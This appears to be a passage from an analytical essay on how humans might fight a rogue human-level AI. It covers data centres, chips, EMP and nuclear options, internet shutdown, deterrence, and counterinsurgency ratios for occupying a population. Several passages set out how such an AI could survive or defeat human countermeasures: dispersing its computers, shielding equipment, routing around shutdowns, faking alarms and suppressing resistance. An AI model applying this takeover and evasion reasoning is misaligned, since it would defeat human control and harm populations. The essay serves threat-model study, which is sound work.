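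To cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's view that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". So while the machine side still depended on human workers, it would destroy itself by killing them. People would lose that protection once the machines' industry was self-sufficient.

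The study gives good reason to think that some people would survive a war with AI, but survivors would not necessarily be able to retake control. The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands had 9 million inhabitants in 1940, and it surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 of them in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000.

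The ratio is too low, because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. The Dutch government also carried on from London. But the example shows that fear of further attacks can make an army stop fighting while nearly everyone is still alive. The Observatory has a superintelligent AI in mind, but a human-level AI could make the same threat. People might have no equivalent threat in return if Shulman is right that copies would not fear deletion.

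### Electricity and cooling

The machine side's most visible weakness is its need for electricity. Epoch AI's public list of large AI data centres covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Together they could draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. Computers account for 15.7 GW of that, and cooling and other equipment account for the rest. The largest site has over 1.2 GW of computers, and the five largest have 28% of the total.

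Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI uses pictures of that equipment to estimate a site's power capacity, as described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Its estimates of computer power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It has more trouble finding sites under 100 megawatts.

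Losing the largest computing sites would hurt the machine side but not defeat it, because most AI chips are elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in late 2025, the 13 large American sites it then tracked had only about 15% of the world's AI computing power.

The AI could also command an army from a very small site. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If each copy of the AI needs 10^14, as Karnofsky assumed, one H100 could run up to ten copies, and 1 MW of computers could run about 12,000. With cooling, those computers would use about as much electricity as a small town. Even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, 1 MW could still run about 120 planners.

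The machine side would therefore still have commanders if humans shut down the large sites, but it would lose most of the copies that ran factories, studied camera footage and steered machines, which might slow its war effort considerably. Replacing the sites would also take time. Epoch AI found that a data centre takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, at a cost of around $30 billion.

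People might also suffer if the data centres stopped. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that American government, defence and infrastructure systems increasingly rely on AI, so trouble in the data centres could make other vital systems fail. Humans who had not prepared manual controls for their hospitals and water supply could lose those services when the AI shut down.

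### Chips and spare parts

Chip production is far more concentrated than computing. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (DW, 2026) gives the same figure for the most advanced chips used in AI.

TSMC had a record 72.5% of all contract chipmaking sales, including older types of chip, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its closest rivals, Samsung and the Chinese company SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

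Replacement chip plants would be slow to build because making chips takes tacit knowledge. Klingler-Vidra says TSMC struggled to hire skilled staff for its new plant in Arizona and flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan. The machine side might use chips from a few generations earlier, but these would need about four times as much electricity, since by her figures the newest chips use 75% less.

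But a halt in chip production would take a long time to weaken an AI that already had millions of chips. If 5% of them failed each year, 77% would still work after five years. The AI could not expand its computing, and it might run short of chips for new drones much sooner, but the copies already running its forces could keep working for years. A halt would also deprive people of phones, cars and medical equipment.

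Data centres need spare parts even when nobody attacks them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. An AI that was only running copies of itself, not training, could often move them to another server, but it would still need someone to replace the broken one. As long as people did that work, they could let faults pile up by going on strike.

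### Whether people could hack the machines

A data centre also needs connections to the machines it commands. Responsible Statecraft claims that when a weapon is on a network, "the means to remotely defeat it is already built into the design". It cites 12,077 cyberattacks that the American defence department reported between 2015 and 2021, and 50,000 flaws that friendly hackers in one programme had found in the department's systems by March 2024.

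These numbers show that a large military network has many flaws, but not that an enemy could disable its weapons whenever it wanted. Most of the department's 24 million or more networked devices are not weapons. An attacker has to find a flaw that matters, reach the right machine and act before anyone repairs it. Finding 50,000 flaws also gives the defender a chance to fix them, and human-level AI could assign thousands of copies to check its own code, so people would probably need loyal AI to keep up.

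Responsible Statecraft is more convincing when it argues that faults can spread between connected systems. It describes the 2023 crash of an American F-35 fighter, whose pilot ejected after an electrical fault, not an attack, knocked out the radios, navigation system and helmet display. Tightly connected machines could suffer similar failures in a war, and the failures would be harder to diagnose under fire.

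Autonomous machines need less communication. A remotely controlled drone on a 30-minute flight needs its link for most of that time, whereas an autonomous one might receive its orders in a few seconds before launch. That leaves much less opportunity to jam the signal or send a false command. But without a link during the flight, the drone can't receive corrections, learn from other copies or use the AI in the data centre to identify what its sensors detect.

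Small programs working alone can be easy to fool. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* describes how engineers trained a detection system for several days on American marines walking around, then challenged eight marines to approach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A person watching the video would have noticed them at once, and so would human-level AI. The machine side would therefore have to choose between controlling its drones over links that people can jam and relying on simple onboard software that people can deceive. Better onboard chips would make this choice easier but would also make each drone more expensive.

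Humans would have the same problem with any networked weapons they still held. Rifles, older artillery and paper maps would still work, but they are a poor substitute for modern weapons against drones.

### Flaws that every copy shares

Identical machines are cheap to make and easy to repair, but they all have the same weaknesses. Suppose each drone design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would let people disable every drone of that type. If the machine side uses a single design, it has a 10% chance of losing its whole fleet. If it divides the fleet equally among ten unrelated designs, it still loses a tenth of its drones on average, but the chance of losing them all is one in 10 billion.

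People fighting a stronger enemy would be better off if all its drones shared a single design, because the whole fleet could then fail at once. That might decide the war in their favour, whereas they would probably lose a long war of attrition even after destroying a tenth of the drones.

A quick fix would reach only the copies of the AI that could still receive it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to restart many computers by hand over the following days. A flaw that made robots shut down could be worse, since the repair robots might have it too.

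A careful AI would test each update on a few machines first and keep several different designs in service. It would need more kinds of spare parts, and it would lose some of the benefit of sharing what one copy learns with all the others. If it also used different AI systems to avoid shared errors of judgment, those systems might have different goals.

People differ from one another more than copies of an AI do. They have different immune systems, training and opinions, so a trick or an illness that affects one person may not affect the next. Their differences also make it harder for them to agree on a plan.

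### Which weaknesses would last

The machine side could remove some of these weaknesses if it had time. It could divide the 20.4 GW of large data centres into about 400 sites of 50 MW each, which would be harder to find, and losing one would do less damage. But it would then have to guard four times as many sites and many more cables and roads. It could also build autonomous weapons that worked without radio, store spare parts, and shield important equipment against an electromagnetic pulse.

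Governments might make AI infrastructure harder to disable before a war with an AI begins. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict with other countries. Spare power supplies and backup sites would be useful against a foreign attack, but they would also help any AI that later took control of them.

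The AI would find it harder to disperse its factories than the computers it runs on. A few thousand copies could run in an ordinary warehouse, but steelworks, mines and chip plants need heavy equipment, a lot of power and a steady supply of materials. People would have a better chance of stopping the AI's production than of finding every computer that could command its forces. Chipmaking would probably stay concentrated longest, because the AI would need years to build plants elsewhere and learn to run them.

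On the human side, towns could dig wells, store food and train more medics, but they could not shorten the 20 years it takes to raise a new generation. This would matter only in a very long war. Over those 20 years, an automated industry that doubled every two years would grow about a thousandfold.

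## Nuclear strikes, electromagnetic pulse and attacks on data centres

If people could not outlast AI forces that kept growing, they might try to cripple them within days. Their most destructive weapons are nuclear, and could destroy factories and data centres directly or damage electronics across a whole country with an electromagnetic pulse.

### Who would still command the weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But leaders still depend on satellites, radars and communication lines to know what is happening. An AI that ran the software in those systems could hide an attack, fake one or imitate a commander's voice. In 1983, Soviet warning satellites wrongly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that the alarm was false. A human-level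 AI could make a false alarm much more convincing.

Humans are most likely to still command nuclear forces in the dependent stage, because armies would have had the least time to automate. Missile crews and technicians would still be people, who could question a suspicious order. By the self-sufficient stage, governments might have automated their nuclear forces along with everything else, as Cotra expects of armies in general. But a government could choose to keep people in its missile bases long after its factories could run without them.

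Nuclear forces are also better protected than civilian industry against electromagnetic pulse (EMP). William Graham and Peter Pry were the chairman and chief of staff of the EMP Commission, which Congress set up in 2001 to study the threat. They write in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* (2017) that the Defense Department made major efforts during the Cold War to ensure that American leaders and strategic forces could keep operating after a pulse. Nobody thought it necessary to do the same for power stations and telephone networks.

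### How an electromagnetic pulse does damage

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its radiation knocks electrons out of molecules in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them send a burst of energy, called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), towards the ground. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) explains that the radiation does not directly harm people below, but wires pick up the energy like antennas and carry it into whatever they are connected to.

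The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2019), a non-profit research organisation for the power industry, divides the electromagnetic pulse into three parts. The first is extremely short and can damage electronics. The second resembles the effect of nearby lightning and does little to the grid. The third resembles a severe solar storm and can drive damaging currents through long power lines and the transformers at their ends.

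The initial pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. A wire one centimetre long could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy many small components. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, so the same wire inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and brick give less protection, but it is still significant. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) reports that in EPRI's own tests, buildings with metal on all six sides did best and adequately protected the devices that detect faults on the grid.

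Many large data centres are windowless boxes, which would give them some accidental protection from an electromagnetic pulse. Cables are a weak point, and longer ones pick up more energy. The EMP Commission calculated that a 200-foot network cable would pick up roughly seven times as much as the 25-foot cable in its tests. Many data centre operators have taken no measures against a pulse, according to Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*. The AI side could add metal shielding, filters and surge protectors, all of which already exist.

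### RAND's four conditions

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, later examined how people might fight an AI that had already spread around the world. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" in such discussions. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

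The AI he has in mind can survive without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale. It is therefore already self-sufficient, and some of his arguments also assume that it is very clever. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He thinks HEMP could work only under four conditions:

1. The pulse does enough damage to electronics on the ground.
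2. Enough suitable weapons are available.
3. The AI suffers more than people do.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

Vermeer considers it highly uncertain how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do. The damage would depend on the shielding, wiring and surge protection of millions of different devices, and he sees no practical way to find out without setting off a pulse. A pulse might harm power lines more than the chips inside data centres. Damage to the power lines could still stop an AI whose chips survived, once its backup power ran out.

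The number of weapons depends on how much land the attack has to cover. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives a weak pulse. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States that strongly would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take

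15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150.

The world's nuclear arsenals are large enough for this, but the attacker would also need suitable designs and enough missiles. The explosions could not all happen at once, which might give the AI time to respond. Vermeer assumes that the available weapons would be enough if people only had to hit a country's data centres.

### How long the power would stay off

Whether a pulse would harm the AI more than people depends largely on the electricity grid, and the main American studies disagree about how badly a pulse would damage it. The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) warned that a single explosion could shut down much of the grid almost instantly and leave parts of it without power for months, or for a year or more. American factories no longer made some essential components, and a replacement ordinarily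 took up to a year to arrive. After a storm, power companies borrow repair crews from other regions, but after a pulse those crews would be busy at home. The commission also exposed common industrial control systems to a simulated pulse, and every one failed in some way.

In 1999, radar on a ship 25 miles off San Diego interfered with the wireless controls of the local water and gas companies, which had to send technicians to turn the valves by hand. An electromagnetic pulse might leave thousands of machines needing similar hands-on work. In the dependent stage, the AI would have to rely on human technicians for this work, and they might refuse to help.

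EPRI reached a milder conclusion in 2019, after three years of laboratory tests and modelling with more than 60 power companies. It found that a pulse could black out a region but would not bring down the whole national grid, and that it would do little damage to large transformers. It expected recovery to take about as long as it does after other large power cuts, but only if companies first installed protection against the initial pulse.

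EPRI admitted that some of its findings were inconclusive, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, because it did not know how damaged protective devices would behave or what would happen to power station controls. It had also studied only the high-voltage transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything", as one of its engineers said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, made up of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts, reviewed the study, and OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) sets out the task force's counterarguments.

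EPRI's study gives good reason to doubt that one explosion would cut power to the whole United States for a year. It is much less reassuring about 50 to 100 explosions, which would leave few undamaged regions to send help. The power companies that funded the study also had an interest in its result, because they would have to install any protection it recommended.

### Harm to people and the risk of retaliation

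Graham and Pry repeat a claim that a long blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. The claim goes back to a congressional hearing in 2008, where Graham was asked whether so many could die. He answered that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. He based this on how people had lived in the past, not on a model of how a modern country would respond to a blackout. The commission was more cautious in its report, where it wrote that "many people may ultimately die" in cities and suburbs, but that the country could manage the danger if it prepared.

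Even a much smaller death toll could ruin an uprising. People would lose water pumps, hospitals and communications just when they needed to organise. Vermeer thinks crippling human infrastructure would be extremely counterproductive if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups.

The balance would be better for people in the dependent stage, when the machine side would need human crews to restart its factories after a blackout. If those crews worked only for the human side, people could choose where to restore power. In the self-sufficient stage, robots could do the repairs and, unlike people, would not need food.

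Other countries might respond to a worldwide HEMP attack with nuclear weapons of their own, because it would damage their infrastructure and the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war on their warning systems. Vermeer says that the United States would have to communicate its intentions credibly beforehand, even to its partners. The AI might block those messages or send false ones, so governments would be safer if they had agreed on a procedure before the war with the AI began.

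He concludes that it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions will hold, especially for a worldwide attack. Even if each had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. The machine side in this scenario has factories in fixed locations, so people would not need to attack the whole world. But if they knew where those factories were, cutting their power lines would do less harm to everyone else.

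### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would kill far fewer people than a nuclear attack, and it could cut off an AI's copies from one another and from the machines they command. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet and doubts that the United States could make any of them work completely without other countries' help.

The companies that run the internet's main routes could stop most traffic by no longer announcing those routes to other networks. But a government would have to control nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

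A government could instead shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep temporary copies of the information. Vermeer doubts this would stop a clever AI, because it could use numerical addresses directly. Ordinary network engineers know how to do that, so a human-level AI would too.

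People could also disconnect the internet's cables. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and companies have built or planned over 600 undersea cables. A small share of the exchanges carries much of the traffic, so disabling those would slow communication badly. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

Even a partial network shutdown might help the human side. A few surviving links could carry orders to a garrison but not live video from a million drones, so the AI would have to rely more on the drones' onboard software, which is easily fooled. People would also lose payments, hospital systems and their own means of organising. The shutdown would contain the AI, but its copies would keep running, so people would still have to capture or switch off the computers, coordinating by radio or messenger.

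### Programs that hunt the AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools have a somewhat better chance than the other two options, although nobody has built the kind he describes. "Digital vermin" would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI would both have to break into computers that the rogue AI was defending. Digital vermin would also need to change themselves to survive there. People might want a switch to turn them off after the war, but the rogue AI could look for that switch too. Tight restrictions on hunter/killer AI could help people keep control of it, but it may then lose to an opponent with no restrictions. If people remove the restrictions, it may become a second rogue AI.

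According to Vermeer, a hunter AI's main advantage is that it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal processing power from scattered devices. In this scenario the machine side may own the data centres, which could reverse the advantage. A hunter would help people most if loyal governments or companies had kept large data centres of their own.

Vermeer would combine the tools, perhaps sending hunters first, then restricting the internet to stop the AI from spreading, and keeping HEMP as a last resort. He thinks even this might fail, and puts more trust in preventing the crisis and in plans that governments agree on beforehand.

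### Nuclear strikes on factories

A direct nuclear strike would destroy a building more reliably than an electromagnetic pulse. Metal shielding against a pulse would not save a drone factory or power station from a nearby nuclear explosion, and one missile that got through the defences would be enough. The world has far more nuclear warheads than very large data centres, but small sites could still run enough copies of the AI to command an army. Nuclear strikes would therefore do more lasting harm to the AI's heavy industry than to its ability to command its forces.

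Much of that industry is close to where people live. Explosions and fallout would kill workers and their families, and fires could reduce food supplies worldwide by causing a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and cools the ground for years. Xia and colleagues (2022, Nature Food) combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than 2 billion people could starve to death after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

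These estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise that high to cause a nuclear winter. A few strikes on isolated plants would also burn far less than an attack on cities. The danger would grow with each city that burned, and much faster if another country retaliated.

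Famine would directly weaken only the human side. A darkened sky would cut the AI's solar power, but it could use other power stations. If the AI still depended on human workers, it would lose some of them too. Once self-sufficient, it could wait while its attackers ran out of food. They might destroy most of its factories and still be unable to govern or rebuild what was left.

### Deterring an AI

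People might gain more from threatening to use nuclear weapons than from using them. Deterrence works if the AI values something that people can destroy, believes they would destroy it, and expects to keep it by complying. Even a copy of the AI that does not fear deletion may want its side's factories to survive, because it needs them to achieve its goals.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the AI values complete control at 1 and a settlement with people at v. If it refuses to settle, it thinks people will attack with probability p, and that a share s of what it has would survive. Refusing is then worth

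(1 − p) + p × s,

and the AI does better to settle if

p > (1 − v)/(1 − s).

If a settlement is worth half as much to the AI as complete control and nothing would survive an attack, the threat works when the AI thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people would carry it out. If 30% would survive, that threshold rises to about 71%. If half would survive, the threat fails, because even a certain attack would leave the AI no worse off than settling. People therefore lose their power to deter the AI as it spreads out, shields its equipment and learns to rebuild without human help.

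The AI would also consider whether human leaders were willing to starve their own population. They might be if they expected everyone to die anyway, but probably not if the AI offered food, peace and a comfortable life. The AI could also threaten people's cities in return. If it believed the leaders' threat, it would have a reason to attack them and their communications before they could carry it out.

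Smaller threats may be easier to believe. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post about an AI that escapes from its developers, discusses kill switches as a form of democratic leverage. People could cut off one data centre with such a switch without killing anyone, and use it again if the AI broke its word. They would have to install the switch before the AI controlled the building.

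### Sabotage of data centres by states

Some writers propose that states should threaten one another's data centres long before any war with an AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if one country tried to build a superintelligent AI, its rivals would fear falling permanently under that country's power and would sabotage the project, and because every country would know this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and do not advocate attacks.

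The attacker could start with covert sabotage and go on to open cyberattacks, with missiles or bombs as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds steps such as secretly corrupting the AI model and destroying its chip supply chains. It argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and sabotage it. Governments could strengthen both abilities. They could also agree to dismantle data centres and chip plants, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

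Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it has little direct bearing on a war with human-level AI that already has an army. But a country that had prepared to sabotage foreign data centres would know where they were and how to damage them. It could use that knowledge against the AI if it still controlled its own weapons and cyber units.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out two weaknesses in the idea of deterring AI projects by threatening to attack them. First, AI projects may no longer need big data centres as programs become more efficient and developers learn to spread training over many places. Second, if projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, and a country that wanted to preserve deterrence might fire at a data centre and risk a nuclear war. If humans were fighting an AI that held robots and weapons,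 the first problem would make the AI's computers hard to find, and the second would leave people with only the most dangerous weapons to use against it.

Both problems grow with time, which is one reason why attacks on data centres work best early. At the start, the machine side has fewer sites, weaker defences and more need of human repair crews. Its industry also grows more slowly, so it takes longer to recover. Destroying half of its capacity sets it back by one doubling time, and destroying 90% sets it back by about 3.3, if it then grows again at its old rate:

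| Capacity destroyed | Setback if it doubles every 4 years | Every 2 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 75% | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 13 years | 7 years | 3 years |

The table leaves out anything people did in the meantime. If the machine side still needed human builders and they refused to work, it might never recover from a single night of strikes. If its industry were self-sufficient, people would have to keep finding and hitting new sites year after year.

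## Holding down a hostile population

If people could not destroy the machine side's factories and data centres, they might still make the country around them impossible to govern. Guerrillas have beaten much stronger armies this way. But most of those armies could go home, and many depended on local people to help them rule.

### How many guards a population needs

Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the population they had to control. He argued that the number of guerrillas has little effect on the size of force needed, because most of the force has to protect and watch ordinary people so that the guerrillas can't get food and recruits from them. A village needs guards whether 20 or 200 guerrillas are hiding nearby.

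The ratios he found varied widely. The last two columns of the table apply them to a country about the size of the United States and to the whole world:

| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 people | For 330 million people | For 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany, from 1945 | 2.2 | 730,000 | 18 million |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million | 46 million |
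| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million | 53 million |
| British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland | about 20 | 6.6 million | 160 million |

Later writers turned the highest ratio into a rule of thumb, and the American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 recommended 20 to 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents. Quinlivan was more careful, calling his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and saying that a large enough force was necessary for success but did not guarantee it. He also concluded that some countries have too many people for any outside force to stabilise.

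The machine side would need 16 to 32 years to build 160 million ground robots at a rate of 5 to 10 million a year, which was Denain and Rivière's more ambitious estimate for humanoid production in 2030. But one year's output could be enough to garrison a single large country.

Robots would also need less rest. By Quinlivan's figures, an army that gives its soldiers a year at home after each six-month tour needs three soldiers for every one it deploys. Deployed soldiers also have to sleep. Twenty guards working eight hours a day provide 160 hours of guarding, which eight robots could match by working 20 hours each. The requirement would then fall to about 2.6 million robots for the large country and 64 million for the world. This assumes that a robot at a checkpoint is as useful as a soldier, which is not yet true of any robot.

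Researchers disagree about the rule of thumb. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 conflicts since the Second World War and found that results closely followed the number of government troops per insurgent, the measure Quinlivan had rejected. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. By that standard, 6.6 million guards would be enough against 660,000 fighters, which is one person in 500. If one person in 100 took up arms, the machine side would need 33 million guards.

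In a 2011 article in *Security Studies*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman compared 171 campaigns and found that larger forces tended to do better, but with no distinct change at 20 per 1,000. *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford 2016) likewise reports general agreement that more troops help. The rule is therefore best treated as a rough guide to the size of force needed.

An AI that ruled by fear and had few human helpers would need an unusually large force to control a hostile population. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces need more troops per inhabitant when they rely on coercion than when they try to win people's support. A study published by the U.S. Army finds that a more intense insurgency requires more troops, but that the total falls as local people make up more of the force.

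### What cameras can replace

Much of a security force's work is watching people, and software can do a growing share of that. In China's Xinjiang region, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police combine camera footage, phone inspections and checkpoint records in a database that picks out people for investigation. In one week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, according to a police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

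Even with this technology, the government sought many more police. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policing, counted advertisements for close to 100,000 security jobs in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016, or about four new posts per 1,000 inhabitants. The government needed people to staff the checkpoints, visit homes and run the camps.

Surveillance seems to discourage protest. The economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Reuters reported in 2023 that cameras had helped police find and detain protesters in the Moscow metro. Human officers still made the arrests in both China and Moscow.

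Automated identification also makes mistakes, and when fighters are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most of the people flagged are not fighters. Suppose one person in 1,000 in a country of 330 million is a fighter, and a system flags 90% of fighters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 297,000 fighters and about 3.3 million other people, so only about one in 12 people flagged would be a fighter.

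A human police force would take years to investigate so many suspects. If each case took ten hours to read, 10 million copies of an AI could divide the work and finish in less than four hours. The copies could also join online resistance groups under false names, thousands at a time. People would then have to organise face to face with others they already knew, which is safer but much slower.

The machine side would then have to search the cellars and make the arrests. If half of a security force's time goes on watching people, which cameras could do instead, and robots work 20 hours a day, four robots could replace the 20 guards per 1,000 people. A country of 330 million would need about 1.3 million robots, and the world would need 32 million. The one-half figure is a guess, but the machine side would still need some physical presence however good the cameras became. Drones could reduce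 the number of robots further only by killing suspects instead of arresting them.

### Why weak sides have won

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain how Vietnamese, Algerian and other nationalists had defeated industrial powers. Few of them won on the battlefield, and none could invade the enemy's home country. They won because the war mattered more to them. They were fighting for survival, while the occupier was fighting a limited war that competed with its other goals.

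The occupier could have sent far more troops, but politics at home prevented it. Even at the peak of the Vietnam War, the United States had less than a quarter of 1% of its population there. As costs rose without a victory, voters and politicians turned against the war. In Algeria, French troops destroyed the rebel network in the capital, but their use of torture helped turn opinion in France against the war, and France gave up within four years. Soldiers can also lose the will to fight. Mack notes that some American troops in Vietnam mutinied, deserted or murdered their officers.

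In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) objects that strong countries often care deeply about small wars. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa partly because it thought its whole empire depended on the sea route to India. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly or why weak sides have won more often since 1950.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight. A weak side's usual indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. A strong side's is what he calls barbarism, which includes murdering civilians and putting them in concentration camps. He compared wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces.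 When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite kinds, the weak side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7.

The weak side's 63% success rate needs some caution because it comes from about 14 victories. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces figures from Arreguín-Toft's later book, in which the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy in only 22 wars and the same kind in 151. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, so people who fought the machines to a stalemate would count as winners in his statistics but would not have retaken control.

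### An occupier with no voters

Most of what Mack describes would not work against the machine side. It has no voters to tire of the war and no parents grieving for dead soldiers. If copies of the AI don't fear deletion, as Shulman expects, its forces would not mutiny to save themselves. France could withdraw from Algeria and survive, but the machine side's factories and power stations are in the country it is trying to hold, so losing that country could destroy it. The war would therefore matter as much to the machine side as to the humans fighting against it.

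Mack thought that even dictatorships could tire of a limited war, because their leaders also argue over money. His example was Portugal, where younger officials wanted closer ties with Europe instead of colonial wars in Africa. Army officers overthrew the Portuguese government in 1974, just after he finished the article. Something similar could happen to the machine side only if its AI systems disagreed about what the war was worth.

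Delay could also help guerrillas less against machines than against a human government. In Arreguín-Toft's theory, guerrillas gain from delay because a strong country expects a quick victory and its leaders look incompetent when none comes. But if the machine side's industry doubled every two years, it would grow more than fivefold during a war of average length between sides using opposite strategies. The guerrillas would have to do enough damage to stop that growth.

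Humans would have two advantages. The first comes from a problem for occupying armies that Mack takes from Mao Zedong, the Chinese communist guerrilla leader. An army that spreads out to control territory becomes weak everywhere, and one that gathers its forces leaves most places unguarded. Robots would have the same problem until there were enough of them.

Occupation would also tie up robots that could otherwise build factories, so the machine side might abandon areas that took more resources to hold than they produced. Guerrillas could win a province that way, much as colonial rebels won independence. But colonial powers had their industry overseas and usually stopped threatening the rebels after withdrawing, whereas the machine side could return with a larger force.

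The machine side might not need to occupy much territory. If it had 400 important sites and put 2,000 robots at each (an invented number), it would need 800,000 robots, or 0.5% of the 160 million calculated for the whole world. It would also have to protect the roads and cables between the sites. In the self-sufficient stage, it could let people govern themselves everywhere else, as long as they stayed away from its industry and didn't build an army.

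### Reprisals

Arreguín-Toft thinks guerrilla warfare depends on an enemy who shows some restraint, because guerrillas leave their families and farms where the enemy can reach them. After the British captured the first Boer capital in 1900, the surviving commanders were closely divided over whether to fight on as guerrillas, and they chose to because they had faith in British decency. The British then put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost the war.

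Arreguín-Toft's other example of an unrestrained strategy is Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859. Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns and then disappeared into the forest, until the Russians cut down enough of it to bring up heavy artillery. An AI using drones with heat-sensing cameras might be able to find fighters hiding in a forest without cutting it down.

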